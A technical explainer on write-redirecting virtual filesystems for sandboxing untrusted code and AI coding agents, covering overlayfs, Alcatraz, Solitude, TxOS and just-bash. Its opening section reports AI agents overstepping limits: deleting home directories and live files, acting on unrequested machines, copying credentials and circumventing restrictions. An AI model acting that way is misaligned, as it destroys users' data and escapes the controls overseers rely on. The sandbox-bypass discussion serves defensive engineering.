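# Virtual filesystems that redirect writes to memory for sandboxing untrusted code: design and limitations

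## Files, writes and the places where they can be intercepted

A virtual filesystem is software that responds to a program's file operations as a disk would, but may store the data elsewhere. One of its uses is sandboxing, which means running code inside limits so that it cannot harm the machine. The program opens, edits and deletes files as usual, while the virtual filesystem keeps the changes in memory, or in some designs in a separate directory on disk, and leaves the real files unchanged. When the program has finished, the user can apply the changes or discard them. Researchers were building such systems in the early 2000s for people who wanted to try software they did not trust. People now also use the technique when they let AI coding agents write code and run commands on the machine that holds their work.

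The *host* is the machine that the sandbox protects, including its files and processes. *Untrusted code* is code whose effects nobody has checked, whether it is buggy or hostile. A *redirected write* is a change that the sandbox stores somewhere other than the original file, while the program runs as if the file had changed.

### The Codex deletions of July 2026

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands on the user's computer. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer reported that one of them had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) recounts that the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a production database days later. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files,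 Production Data* reports that Shumer's screenshot showed the command `rm -rf`, which deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash.

On 16 July, Willison (2026) reproduced a statement from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI. The company had investigated a handful of reports and found a common pattern. The user had enabled full access mode, and Codex was running without its sandbox or auto-review, a feature that checks risky actions before they run. The model tried to override the HOME variable to define a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

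HOME is an environment variable, a named piece of text that each process passes on to the processes it starts. On macOS and Linux it holds the path of the user's main folder, say `/home/ana`. An override affects only the process that makes it and any processes it starts afterwards. Sottiaux did not give the exact sequence of commands, but the agent may have set HOME to a temporary path in one shell, then run the cleanup in another, where HOME still had its old value. The operating system would allow this because the agent runs under Ana's account, which owns her files, and the permission check compares accounts, not intentions.

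With its usual restrictions on, Codex would probably have stopped at this point. In the preset that OpenAI's documentation calls `Auto`, Codex freely edits files and runs commands in the working directory, but asks for approval before editing anything outside it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the sandbox as a boundary that determines where Codex can write, whether it can reach the network and which paths stay protected. A write across this boundary fails or waits for a person's approval. Edits inside it change the real files, so a bad deletion there can still destroy the user's project. With redirection, the write appears to the program to succeed, but the change is stored where the user can inspect or discard it.

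Another remedy is to check commands before they run. By 20 August OpenAI had changed Codex so that a deletion command verifies its target first, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a news briefing that relies on The Decoder's reporting. Such checks help, but they are also code and can go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Anthropic's Claude was testing a cleanup script for the developer Sebastien Guillemot. The test correctly classed the home directory as a dangerous target, but its own cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from git, session logs and other traces.

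### From program to disk

To see where a sandbox could step in, take a Python program that adds a line to a shopping list:

`open("/home/ana/list.txt", "a").write("milk\n")`

The Python interpreter carries out this statement by calling `open` and `write`, library functions that come with Python. They collect small pieces of text in a buffer and pass the bytes to the corresponding functions of the operating system's C library when the buffer is full or the file closes.

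None of this code can access the disk directly, because the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode and only the kernel, the core of the operating system, may operate the hardware. The C library therefore makes a *system call* by placing the operation's number and arguments in processor registers and executing an instruction that switches the processor into the kernel.

When a program calls `open`, the kernel finds the file by *path lookup*. For `/home/ana/list.txt`, it starts at the root directory, finds `home` there, then `ana` inside `home`, then `list.txt` inside `ana`. At each directory, it checks whether the account may pass through. If the lookup succeeds, the kernel creates a record of the open file and returns a *file descriptor*, a small whole number such as 3. The later `write` call includes this number and the bytes to write, but not the path.

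Path-based redirection takes effect at lookup, so a file descriptor that was opened before the redirection began and inherited by the program still refers to the original file. Closing inherited descriptors before the untrusted code starts fixes this.

Linux supports dozens of filesystems behind one common interface. The kernel passes the write to the one that holds the file, such as ext4, the usual one on Linux disks. Ext4 copies the bytes into a cache in memory, the system call returns, and the disk receives the data some seconds later. An ordinary write therefore also passes through RAM. Unlike with a redirected write, though, every other process that reads `list.txt` gets the new line at once, and the kernel writes the line to disk without further instructions.

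To delete a file, `rm` makes a system call with the file's path. The kernel looks up the path, and the filesystem removes the name from its directory. The filesystem frees the file's space once no name or open descriptor refers to it. Renaming a file or changing its permissions also goes through the kernel. A sandbox that is supposed to leave the host unchanged must treat all of these operations as writes.

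A *mount* attaches a filesystem to a directory, so a path lookup that reaches the directory continues in that filesystem. For example, a USB stick's files may appear under `/media`. A *mount namespace* is a separate table of mounts for a group of processes, so programs in different namespaces can find different files at the same path. Containers depend on mount namespaces. A *symbolic link* is a small file that contains another path, and lookup continues with that path. *tmpfs* is a Linux filesystem that holds its files in memory, using swap space for overflow if the machine has any. Its files are lost when it is unmounted or the power goes off.

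Links can defeat a naive attempt at isolation. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports on a developer who had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, much like symbolic links. These junctions led back to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, the deletion followed them and removed about 55,550 files, 48,218 of them from the live environment, in less than two minutes. A redirecting filesystem that covered the whole disk would have caught those deletions, but one that covered only the test folder might not have, depending on how it resolved the links.

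### Four interception points

An *interception point* is the level at which the sandbox catches file operations. The shopping-list example passes four of them.

The first place to intercept writes is the interpreter. An interpreter can implement `write` and `rm` so that they only change a table in its own memory. Code that runs on it has no instruction for reaching the disk unless the interpreter's author supplies one. However, it can run only programs in the interpreted language, which rules out the compiled tools that most software projects need. An interpreter that runs in the same operating-system process as a larger application is an *in-process sandbox*, and a flaw in it can expose everything the application may access.

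At the next interception point, a sandbox can leave the interpreter unchanged and replace the library functions, so that the name `open` refers to a substitute that works on files in memory. This requires no special privileges and adds very little running time, but it intercepts only calls made through the replaced name. A Python extension written in C calls the C library directly, and a new process starts with its own, unaltered functions.

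Intercepting system calls is more reliable, since every program needs them to open a file, whatever its language. Linux can pause a program at a system call and notify a *supervising process*, which inspects the arguments and then allows the call, refuses it or supplies its own result. Each pause requires switching to another process and back, which noticeably slows a program that opens thousands of small files. A program can also map a file into memory and then change it without making a system call, so the supervisor has to redirect the file when the program opens it rather than at the first write. Finally, the program could change a path after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel uses it. The supervisor avoids this race by copying the path first and performing the operation itself on the copy.

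The last place to intercept writes is the kernel's filesystem layer. An administrator mounts a redirecting filesystem over a directory, and it then handles every path lookup below that directory, whatever library or language the program uses. On Linux, overlayfs does this inside the kernel. FUSE instead forwards the operations from the kernel to an ordinary process that implements the filesystem, which makes new designs easier to write but slows each operation. A mount covers only the paths below it, and creating one requires privileges or a kernel feature that substitutes for them. The untrusted code still shares a kernel with the host.

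Some damage bypasses all four because another process does the writing. A database server, for example, changes its own files when a client sends it a command. If an agent connects to the server and empties the tables, as seems to have happened to Lemos, a sandbox around the agent's file operations records nothing unusual. To prevent this, the sandbox must also control network and inter-process connections.

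### One file edited, one deleted, one created

After intercepting an operation, the sandbox must store the change and give the program a consistent view of its files. The most common scheme has two layers. The *base files* are the real files, which the program may see but not change. The *writable layer* holds redirected writes, in RAM or on disk. The program works in a merged view of the two. The rules below are those of overlayfs, as Brown describes them in the Linux document *Overlay Filesystem*. Brown calls the base files the lower layer and the writable layer the upper layer.

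Suppose a folder contains `prices.csv` and `old.log`. An agent edits the first, deletes the second and creates `total.txt`.

| Step | Base files | Writable layer | Merged view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `prices.csv` (original), `old.log` | empty | `prices.csv` (original), `old.log` |
| Edit `prices.csv` | `prices.csv` (original), `old.log` | `prices.csv` (edited) | `prices.csv` (edited), `old.log` |
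| Delete `old.log` | `prices.csv` (original), `old.log` | `prices.csv` (edited), whiteout for `old.log` | `prices.csv` (edited) |
| Create `total.txt` | `prices.csv` (original), `old.log` | `prices.csv` (edited), whiteout for `old.log`, `total.txt` | `prices.csv` (edited), `total.txt` |

The writable layer starts empty, so when the agent reads `prices.csv`, the data comes from the base files. In a *read-through* like this, the filesystem serves the read from the base files because the writable layer holds no newer version.

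The edit triggers a *copy-up*. Before the agent can change anything, overlayfs makes sure the containing folder exists in the writable layer, creates a file there with the same owner, permissions and timestamp, and copies the contents across. From then on the agent reads and writes the copy. Overlayfs copies the file as soon as a program opens it for writing, even if the program never writes to it, and by default it also does so when a program only changes the file's permissions. It copies the whole file, so if the writable layer is in RAM, adding one line to a 2 GB log takes 2 GB of memory.

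When the agent deletes `old.log`, the filesystem must hide the file without removing it from the base files. It does this by putting a *whiteout*, a marker with the deleted file's name, in the writable layer. Overlayfs then hides both the marker and the base file of that name. If the agent deletes a folder and then makes a new one with the same name, overlayfs marks the new folder as opaque and ignores whatever lies beneath it, so that the old contents don't show through.

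`total.txt` does not exist in the base files, so overlayfs only has to create it in the writable layer. When the agent lists the folder, overlayfs reads the names in the writable layer first, then adds those from the base files, skipping duplicates and any names with whiteouts.

This all relies on *copy-on-write*, in which everyone reads the same original and a copy is made only when someone changes it. Brown compares the permissions in an overlay to those one would get by copying the entire base folder in advance and working in the copy. Copying a 700 GB home directory in advance would be impractical, whereas an overlay delays copying until there is a change.

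At the end, the user can *discard* the changes by emptying the writable layer, or *commit* them by applying them to the base files. In the example, a commit overwrites the original `prices.csv`, adds `total.txt` and deletes the original `old.log`, which the whiteout had only hidden. If the July commands had run over such an overlay, the writable layer would have filled with whiteouts and the home directory would have looked empty to Codex. The user could then have restored everything by discarding the changes.

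### What redirection protects, and from whom

Security engineers distinguish between *integrity* (whether files can be altered or deleted), *confidentiality* (whether they can be read) and *availability* (whether the machine keeps working). Redirecting writes mainly protects integrity, which is why the column for the base files in the table never changes. It does not protect confidentiality, because read-through lets the program read the real files, and a program that can read a password file can send it elsewhere if it has a network connection.

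OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the models, describes one incident that involved a loss of integrity and another that involved a breach of confidentiality. In the first, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the models, could not find them under those names, picked three others without asking, killed running processes there and removed working copies that may have held unsaved work. In the second, a job could not read its cloud files, so the model searched hidden credential caches on the local machine and copied access tokens to another machine. A redirecting filesystem on the user's own machine would have prevented neither incident, because the deletions happened on other computers and the filesystem would have handled reading the tokens like any other read.

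Redirecting writes to memory can make availability slightly worse. A program that writes endlessly fills the disk on an ordinary machine, but with a writable layer in RAM it fills the memory that every other process needs. The standard solution is to limit the layer's size. Endless loops and runaway processes need separate limits because they don't involve files.

The protection a design gives also depends on the kind of program it has to contain. A buggy program calls ordinary functions with the wrong arguments but doesn't try to bypass the sandbox, so replacing a few library functions may well be enough to contain it. A hostile program, or one that follows an attacker's instructions, will try every route that its author or the attacker can think of, so the sandbox fails if it leaves even one of them open.

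Coding agents fall between the two. They make plain mistakes, and OpenAI measures how often with a test that plants a user's changes in the working files and scores whether the model completes its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for the earlier GPT-5.5, but both scored 0.44 when the task also had to be completed correctly. The test is designed to provoke overwriting, so these figures are weak evidence of the rate in everyday use. OpenAI also found that the model sometimes circumvents restrictions in its eagerness to complete a task. An agent may therefore work around a sandbox designed only for clumsy programs, even without malice. Redirection has a modest advantage over blocking here, because a write that appears to succeed gives the agent no obstacle to work around.

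### Three questions for any design

The point where the sandbox intercepts file operations determines which programs can run in it and how code can bypass it. It also accounts for much of the slowdown.

The layer beneath the writable one may be the user's entire disk, a single project folder, or nothing. If it is nothing, the program starts with an empty filesystem and somebody has to copy in whatever it needs. This is awkward for a large project, but it is the simplest way to protect secrets, because the program can't use the virtual filesystem to reach a file that nobody has copied in.

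A sandbox for throwaway scripts can discard all captured changes when the process exits. A coding agent produces changes that the user wants to keep, so a person or program has to decide which ones to apply to the real files, which the user may have edited in the meantime. If the writable layer is in RAM, a crash or power cut destroys any changes that haven't yet been applied.

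## Alcatraz and Solitude: keeping a program's changes apart before AI agents

In the early 2000s, the untrusted code that worried most computer users was free software from the internet. *Isolated Program Execution* (2003), by Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar of Stony Brook University, presented Alcatraz, a prototype Linux tool for running such programs safely. Alcatraz sent every file change to a "modification cache" that other processes could not see. When the program ended, it showed the user a summary of the changed files, and the user committed or discarded the changes. Users of YoloFS, a recent filesystem for coding agents, review changes in much the same way.

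Two later papers developed the idea. *One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) moved the interception of file operations into the kernel and showed when a commit is safe. *Alcatraz* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2009) described the two versions side by side.

### Reading the host, writing elsewhere

Under *one-way isolation*, a program can read the host's current files, but the host's processes cannot see what the program writes until the user commits it. A virtual machine has its own disk and isolates in both directions, so a user who wants to test a program there under realistic conditions must first copy the host's files and settings into it, and do so again whenever the host changes.

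Liang and colleagues give the example of a free program that builds photo albums. It has to read the user's pictures and write thumbnails and index pages beside them, so a sandbox that blocks writes would make it useless. A list of permitted files isn't enough, because a program can do harm inside a file it is allowed to change. A compression tool that replaces a document with a file of junk has in effect deleted the document. It is hard to write a rule that forbids this, but a user who opens the result will notice.

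To test this, the researchers altered a real album program, Picturepages, to also add a key to the file that controls who can log in to the user's account remotely. The change was easy to spot in the summary, and they discarded the run. They advise running the viewers and comparison tools for such a review outside the sandbox, because the untrusted program could otherwise tamper with them to make the results look acceptable.

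### Catching the file changes

The first version of Alcatraz needs no administrator rights. A supervising process uses `ptrace`, a Linux facility made for debuggers, to stop the program at each system call. Of the 243 system calls in the Linux kernel of the time, 34 concerned the filesystem. The supervisor mostly has to handle those that take a path, since later reads and writes use the file descriptor returned when the file was opened.

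Ordinary files need only a copy-up into the writable layer, which in Alcatraz is a private directory on disk. For directories, the supervisor keeps a list of created and deleted names and edits each directory listing before the program receives it. The kernel delivers long listings in batches, and if the program has deleted every file in one batch, the supervisor would return an empty batch, which means "end of directory". Alcatraz therefore fetches the whole listing before editing it.

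Ownership and permissions caused more trouble. A copied file belongs to the user who runs Alcatraz, even if the original belonged to someone else, and an ordinary user cannot restore the original owner. The supervisor therefore has to imitate some of the kernel's permission checks, but it cannot imitate all of them. If the program gives itself permission to enter a directory, Alcatraz records the change, but the kernel still applies the original directory's permissions and denies entry.

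Alcatraz guards against the race described earlier, in which a path changes after the check, by moving the path to a random place in the program's memory. This makes a successful change very unlikely but not impossible.

The kernel version avoids these problems by adding a filesystem layer on top of the existing ones, as overlayfs does today. It also keeps a table of file identities, because a Unix file can have several names, known as hard links. Without the table, a program that changed a file under one name would find the old contents under another.

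Liang and colleagues measured how much longer programs took under each version than without isolation:

| Workload | Supervising process | Kernel layer |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a 31 MB document; archiving a 26 MB folder | 30–80% | 3–12% |
| Apache web server under load | about 40% | 2% |
| Postmark, a test that creates, reads and deletes many files | 34% | 18% |
| Compiling a software package, Am-utils | about 60% | under 2% |

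The two versions ran on different computers, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap for compilation, which involves many system calls, is too wide to attribute easily to the hardware.

### Effects that Alcatraz cannot hold back

Alcatraz can hold a file change in a private directory, but a message to another computer takes effect as soon as it arrives. Alcatraz therefore blocks most operations that have effects outside the filesystem. An isolated program cannot send signals to host processes, mount filesystems or write directly to devices, and it can use the network only where a rule allows it.

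One kind of rule permits services that only answer queries, such as the name servers that translate web addresses. Another redirects a connection to a different isolated process. The researchers used this to test an upgrade of the Apache web server. When the new copy tried to use port 80, the usual port for web traffic, Alcatraz gave it port 3080 instead, while the old server kept running for everyone else.

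For services that change something, they proposed proxies that store the program's requests until the commit. A mail proxy, for instance, would accept messages at once but deliver them only after the user approved the run. They did not build one, and they note that it would fail whenever the program needs a reply before continuing.

### When a commit is safe

The host keeps working while the program runs, so when the user accepts the changes, the base files may differ from the ones the program read. To decide when this matters, Sun and colleagues use the database concept of a *transaction*, a group of operations that should take effect as a unit. They treat everything the program did as one transaction, P, and everything the host's processes did in the same period as another, H. They compare three rules for committing the program's changes automatically.

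*Noninterference* requires that neither side wrote anything the other read or wrote. If R is the set of files and directories a transaction read, and W the set it wrote, then:

R(P) ∩ W(H) = ∅, R(H) ∩ W(P) = ∅ and W(P) ∩ W(H) = ∅

This is safe but too strict, because it blocks the commit even if the host finished changing a file before the program first read it.

*Serializability*, the usual standard for databases, is too loose here because it accepts any result that P and H could have produced by running one after the other, in either order. Suppose the program edits a report while somebody deletes the original on the host. Serializability allows the order "P, then H", which leaves no report, even though the user has just reviewed and approved the edited version.

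Sun and colleagues chose *atomic execution at commit time*, which accepts only the order "H, then P". After the commit, the files must be as they would be if the whole program had run instantly at that moment.

Alcatraz can check this by comparing two times for each file or directory the program read. The program's first read must come after the host's last change. The host's filesystem already records the time of the last change, and Alcatraz records the time of the first read. Only reads can cause a conflict, because the host may have changed a file after the program read it. The program's writes have the same effect whenever they happen. The redirected writes were also not visible to the host, so its own work would have been the same if the program had run later. Appending to a file or changing part of it counts as a read followed by a write, since the result depends on the old contents.

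Here is a case that fails. Two settings files should contain the same port number, but `app.conf` has 8080 and `proxy.conf` has 9090. An untrusted program sets out to fix this by copying the number from `app.conf` to `proxy.conf`. Meanwhile, the user copies the number from `proxy.conf` to `app.conf`.

| Time | Event | `app.conf` on host | `proxy.conf` on host | Writable layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
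| 10:00 | Program starts | 8080 | 9090 | empty |
| 10:01 | Program reads `app.conf` | 8080 | 9090 | empty |
| 10:02 | User copies 9090 into `app.conf` | 9090 | 9090 | empty |
| 10:03 | Program writes 8080 to `proxy.conf` | 9090 | 9090 | `proxy.conf`: 8080 |
| 10:04 | Commit without a check | 9090 | 8080 | empty |

Both files would contain 8080 if the program had run first, or 9090 if the user had gone first. The unchecked commit swaps the numbers, which neither order could have done. The criterion catches the error because the program read `app.conf` at 10:01 and the host changed it at 10:02. A simpler check for files changed by both sides would have missed it, since the user changed only `app.conf` and the program only `proxy.conf`.

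When the criterion fails, the user can discard the changes, run the program again on the current files, or merge the conflicting files by hand. A second run usually works if the conflict came from something rare, such as a scheduled job. Sun and colleagues assume that the second run will have the same effect as the first, but this is less certain when the program is a language model, which may choose different commands. Making host processes wait would have prevented all conflicts, but it would have defeated the purpose of shielding the host.

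The criterion can also flag harmless changes as conflicts. Many processes add lines to the same log file, and almost every program looks through the top-level directories, where the host may have created an unrelated file. Sun and colleagues therefore allow the commit to keep both sets of additions if both sides only added lines to a log. They count a new file in a directory as a conflict only if the program had looked for that name. In the Apache test, the access and error logs still caused conflicts, so the researchers left them out and committed the rest.

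The criterion allows one kind of loss that users may not expect. If the program replaces a whole file without having read it, there is no read to check, so the commit overwrites any edit the user has made in the meantime. Strictly speaking, this is correct, because a program run at commit time would have done the same.

### Solitude: isolation that lasts, and a way back

Alcatraz let users try out a program and then decide whether to keep its changes. *Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude* (Jain, Shafique and colleagues, 2008) describes a system for running browsers, mail programs and servers in isolation all the time. Solitude gives each application or group of related applications its own copy-on-write view of the disk, which persists after the application closes. It uses FUSE and keeps the changed files on disk.

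A browser that runs like this for months has to share some files, such as downloads, with the rest of the machine. Solitude controls this with a short policy file for each view. By default, the application can read everything, and its writes stay in the view. The policy can hide a file from the application, allow the user to commit a particular folder, or let writes to a low-risk file go straight to the host. The sample policy for Firefox lets the user commit the download folder and the browser profile, and prevents Firefox from reading a file of private information. Hiding files gives some protection for confidentiality, which Alcatraz did not attempt.

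Solitude's test for conflicts is weaker than Alcatraz's. It lets a file be committed if the host has not changed that file since Solitude copied it. It would therefore have accepted `proxy.conf` in the example above and left the two port numbers swapped.

Users can also commit something malicious by mistake, and Solitude's main addition is a way to undo such commits. It marks each committed file as *tainted*. Any host process that reads a tainted file becomes tainted too, as do the files it then changes and the processes it starts. Solitude logs these operations on a separate machine, where an intruder cannot easily erase them. If a commit turns out to be bad, the user selects it, and the system lists every file that may depend on it. After checking the list, the user can restore those files to their state before the commit.

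This works only if taint doesn't spread to everything, so Jain and colleagues first measured how often programs write to the same files. Over 29 days on one researcher's computer, more than one program wrote to only 173 of the 30,353 files written. On a server the figure was 88,154 of 151,856, but nearly all of the shared files belonged to a group of related mail programs that could share one view.

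A simulation based on recorded activity estimated the effect of a user committing an entire application. Over ten days, Firefox would have tainted 107 of about 276,000 files, and the text editor gedit 222. Solitude would have logged at most 3.2% of the events that the same researchers' earlier recovery system recorded. A person could probably review a list of this size, but the numbers come from normal use, and a real attacker might try to taint as many files as possible.

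Solitude slowed some tasks considerably. Unpacking the Linux source code was slower because it creates many small files, and each operation has to go through FUSE and the code that tracks hard links. Serving a 230 MB download took no longer than usual.

### When a commit stops halfway

Even a commit that passes every check can fail if the system loses power while applying it. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) describes how this can happen with `useradd`, the Linux command that creates an account. The command writes the new user's name to one file and the password data to another. If the machine crashes in between, the new user cannot log in, and running `useradd` again fails because the name already exists. An administrator has to repair the files by hand.

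Alcatraz locks all the files involved until the commit is complete. This stops other processes from using a half-finished result, but a crash releases the locks and leaves the half-finished files behind. Solitude writes a list of the planned operations before it starts committing, so that the system can finish them after a restart. This technique is called *redo logging*.

Porter and colleagues moved the solution into the operating system with TxOS, a modified Linux kernel that lets a program mark the beginning and end of a *system transaction*. During the transaction, the kernel makes every change to private copies in memory. At the end, it locks the originals, replaces them with the copies and releases the locks, so other processes see either all the changes or none. To survive a power cut, TxOS relies on the *journal* of the ext3 filesystem, an area of the disk where ext3 records changes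 before making them. TxOS writes the whole transaction as a single journal entry, which ext3 either completes or ignores after a restart. In over 1,000 trials on a simulated machine, the researchers cut the power during a series of transactions. Every completed transaction survived, and no unfinished one left any changes behind.

A sandbox could apply its captured changes inside such a transaction. The transaction can also serve as a simple sandbox, since it holds a program's writes in RAM until they are committed or discarded. Porter and colleagues ran software installations inside transactions. When a faulty package of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, failed to install, TxOS undid all its changes, and no other process was exposed to the broken files. Installing a working version took about 10% longer than on ordinary Linux.

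Unlike Alcatraz, TxOS may pause a host process that tries to change a file a transaction is using. The process then waits until the transaction ends, which would be awkward if an agent's transaction lasted an hour. The changes also have to fit in memory, and TxOS supports only 150 of the 303 system calls in its version of Linux. It doesn't support networking. A program that sends a message to a process outside the transaction and waits for the answer would wait forever, because the kernel may hold the message until the transaction ends.

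## just-bash: a shell whose writes never reach the disk

Alcatraz and Solitude had to contain ordinary Linux programs, which can attempt any system call. The job is easier if the sandbox supplies the programs itself, as Vercel's just-bash does. It interprets scripts for bash, the usual Linux shell, which carries out typed commands such as `ls` and `rm`. Its versions of `ls`, `rm` and more than 70 other commands are TypeScript functions that work on a virtual filesystem. No real program starts, and by default no change reaches the disk.

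Vercel designed just-bash for AI agents. According to Turso, a database company, language models know commands like `grep` and `sed` well because their training data included so many shell scripts. An agent with a shell can therefore search and edit files without a special tool for each task. But a real shell needs an isolated server or container, unless the owner accepts the risk of letting the agent run commands on the machine. Because just-bash is an interpreter written in TypeScript, it can run inside the developer's own application, and its core also works in a web browser. By August 2026 the package had reached version 3.2.0 and about 1.5 million downloads a week, according to DepScope's *just-bash*, an entry in a directory of software packages.

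### A command without a process

The command `grep TODO notes.txt > todo.txt` finds the lines containing "TODO" and saves them in a new file. To run it, ordinary bash starts `/usr/bin/grep` as a separate process and connects its output to `todo.txt`. From then on, `grep` makes its own system calls.

just-bash first turns the line into a syntax tree, a data structure that records the command, its arguments and the redirection to a file. The interpreter then looks for `grep` in its table of commands and calls the function it finds there. Socket's *just-bash*, a package page with the README of version 3.0.3 (July 2026), shows what such a function looks like when a developer adds one. It receives the arguments, the input text, the current folder, the environment variables and an object called `fs`, and it returns its output, any error text and an exit code. In the example, `grep` reads `notes.txt`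 through `fs`, and the interpreter writes the result to `todo.txt` through the same object.

This object is the interception point, and a script can reach files only through it. A script that names a command missing from the table gets the error "command not found", even if the host has a program of that name. The developers also never import the module that starts other processes in Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

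An application runs a script by passing it to the `exec` function. Variables, shell functions and the current folder reset after each call, but files remain, so an agent can create a file in one call and read it in the next.

### Four filesystems behind one interface

The application chooses which filesystem `fs` refers to. Version 3.0.3 has four:

| Filesystem | Source of reads | Destination of writes |
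|---|---|---|
| `InMemoryFs` (default) | Memory | Memory |
| `OverlayFs` | Memory for changed files, a real folder for the rest | Memory |
| `ReadWriteFs` | A real folder | The same real folder |
| `MountableFs` | Depends on the path | Depends on the path |

`InMemoryFs` has no base files, so the application has to supply any files the script needs. For a large file, the application can supply a function that returns the contents. just-bash calls the function when the script first reads the file and keeps the result, so an unread file takes up almost no memory.

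`ReadWriteFs` writes to the disk instead of redirecting changes to memory, so deleting a file through it deletes the real file. The README warns developers not to point it at the folder where just-bash is installed. A script with write access to that folder could change the sandbox's own code, which would run with the application's full permissions the next time it loaded.

`MountableFs` combines the other filesystems. One of the README's examples mounts a read-only `OverlayFs` of reference documents at `/mnt/knowledge` and a `ReadWriteFs` workspace at `/home/agent`. The agent can copy a document into the workspace and edit it there without changing the original.

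`OverlayFs` is the closest to the two-layer scheme described earlier. Despite its name, it shares no code with the Linux kernel's overlayfs. The command-line version of just-bash uses it and discards all writes when the script ends. That version sets HOME to `/home/user` and shows the project at `/home/user/project`. If a script deleted its home directory, as Codex did in July, the project files would at worst disappear from the script's own view.

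### Reading through `OverlayFs`

Suppose Ana's project is in `/home/ana/shop`, and a script asks for `/home/user/project/src/../package.json`. The just-bash threat model, a list of possible attacks and defences of which a fork of the project keeps a copy, describes the checks on the path. Together with the lookup, they make up five steps:

1. `OverlayFs` rejects the path if it contains a null byte. Many system functions treat this byte as the end of the text, so without the rule a check might examine one path while the operating system opened a shorter one.
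2. It normalises the path by working out each `..`, which means "one folder up". The result is `/home/user/project/package.json`.
3. It checks that the result lies inside the overlay's root folder. A request for `/etc/passwd` fails here, with the same error as for a missing file.
4. It searches the writable layer. If memory holds a version of the file, the script gets that version. If there is a whiteout, the script learns that the file does not exist.
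5. Otherwise it reads through to the disk. It translates the path to `/home/ana/shop/package.json` and finds the canonical path, in which the operating system has resolved every symbolic link. If this differs from the expected path, there is a link along the way, and by default `OverlayFs` refuses the request.

rust-bash's *overlay.rs*, the source code of a similar interpreter in the language Rust, puts whiteouts first in the lookup, then memory, then disk. Searching memory before whiteouts gives the same answer as long as every write to a deleted path also removes its whiteout.

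By default, just-bash does not follow symbolic links. This would have stopped the kind of accident that TechRadar reported, in which a deletion followed links from a test copy to the live files. But some JavaScript package managers fill a project's `node_modules` folder with symbolic links, and a script cannot read through these unless the developer turns links on.

A gap between checking a path and using it could allow a race, as in Alcatraz. just-bash narrows the gap by reading from the canonical path it has just checked. The script could not exploit the remaining gap on its own, because its writes stay in memory and it cannot place a link on the real disk. Another process on the host would have to place the link between the check and the read.

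File size is also limited: just-bash-mcp, a third-party program that makes just-bash 3.1.0 available to agents as a tool, lists a default maximum of 10 MB for any file that `OverlayFs` reads from disk. This limit prevents a script from loading a 2 GB log into the application's memory by opening it.

### Writing, appending, deleting and renaming

When a script replaces a file's whole contents, the overlay stores the new contents in memory under the file's path. It skips copy-up because it does not need the old contents.

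To append to a file, the overlay has to look up the current version. It then adds the new text to the end and stores the result in memory. A test in rust-bash appends a line to a `README.md` that exists on disk, then confirms that the merged view has both lines and the disk copy has only the first.

To delete a file, the overlay removes any version from memory and records a whiteout. The kernel's overlayfs stores whiteouts as special files, but an interpreter can keep a set of paths instead. To delete a folder, the overlay also has to hide everything inside it.

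A rename is harder because the overlay can't change the file's name on disk. It has to store the contents in memory under the new name and hide the old name with a whiteout. Renaming a folder with 5,000 files on an ordinary disk changes a single directory entry, but an overlay that stores each file under its full path has to create 5,000 new entries and may have to read all the contents from disk first.

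Permission changes stay in the virtual filesystem too. `chmod`, which sets a file's permissions, has no effect on the real file.

In the next example, Ana's project contains `package.json`, at version 1.0.0, and a folder `dist` containing `app.js`. An agent's script raises the version number by writing an updated copy of `package.json` and renaming it over the original, a common way to edit a file in a shell. Then the script deletes `dist`.

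| Command | In memory | Whiteouts | On Ana's disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | nothing | none | `package.json` (1.0.0), `dist/app.js` |
| `sed 's/1.0.0/1.1.0/' package.json > new.json` | `new.json` (1.1.0) | none | `package.json` (1.0.0), `dist/app.js` |
| `mv new.json package.json` | `package.json` (1.1.0) | none | `package.json` (1.0.0), `dist/app.js` |
| `rm -r dist` | `package.json` (1.1.0) | `dist` and its contents | `package.json` (1.0.0), `dist/app.js` |

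If the script now runs `cat package.json`, the command reads the version in memory and prints 1.1.0. `ls dist` finds the whiteout and reports that the folder doesn't exist. If Ana opens the same project in her editor, she still sees version 1.0.0 and an intact `dist`. The rename needs no whiteout for `new.json` because that file was never on the disk.

Ana can keep working in the meantime. If she edits a file that the script has not changed, the script's next read returns her new version, as it does under Alcatraz's one-way isolation.

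The README describes no command for committing the changes. To keep the new `package.json`, an application has to read it out of the virtual filesystem and write it to the disk itself. It also has to apply the deletions and check whether Ana has edited the same files since. Alcatraz did this work for the user, with a summary of changes and a test for conflicts, but just-bash leaves it to the developer, who may well skip it.

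Vercel Academy's *In-Memory Implementation* (2026), a lesson in a course on building coding agents, warns about another problem, mismatched paths. The project is at `/home/user/project` inside the sandbox but somewhere else on the host, so a tool that passes a host path to just-bash will not find the file. The lesson's solution is to translate every path at the boundary between the two.

### Trusted and untrusted parties

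In their threat model, the developers assume that a script's author, whether an AI agent or a person, can write anything and wants to read the host's files, steal secrets, run other code or bring down the application. They also distrust data, including web pages and files that a script reads, because an attacker may have prepared it.

The threat model assumes that Node.js, the operating system and everything the application passes to just-bash can be trusted. For example, just-bash does not include `git`, so a developer might add a custom command that starts the host's real `git`. That program makes its own system calls and changes real files. The model also excludes malicious packages among just-bash's own dependencies, because their code would run with the application's rights.

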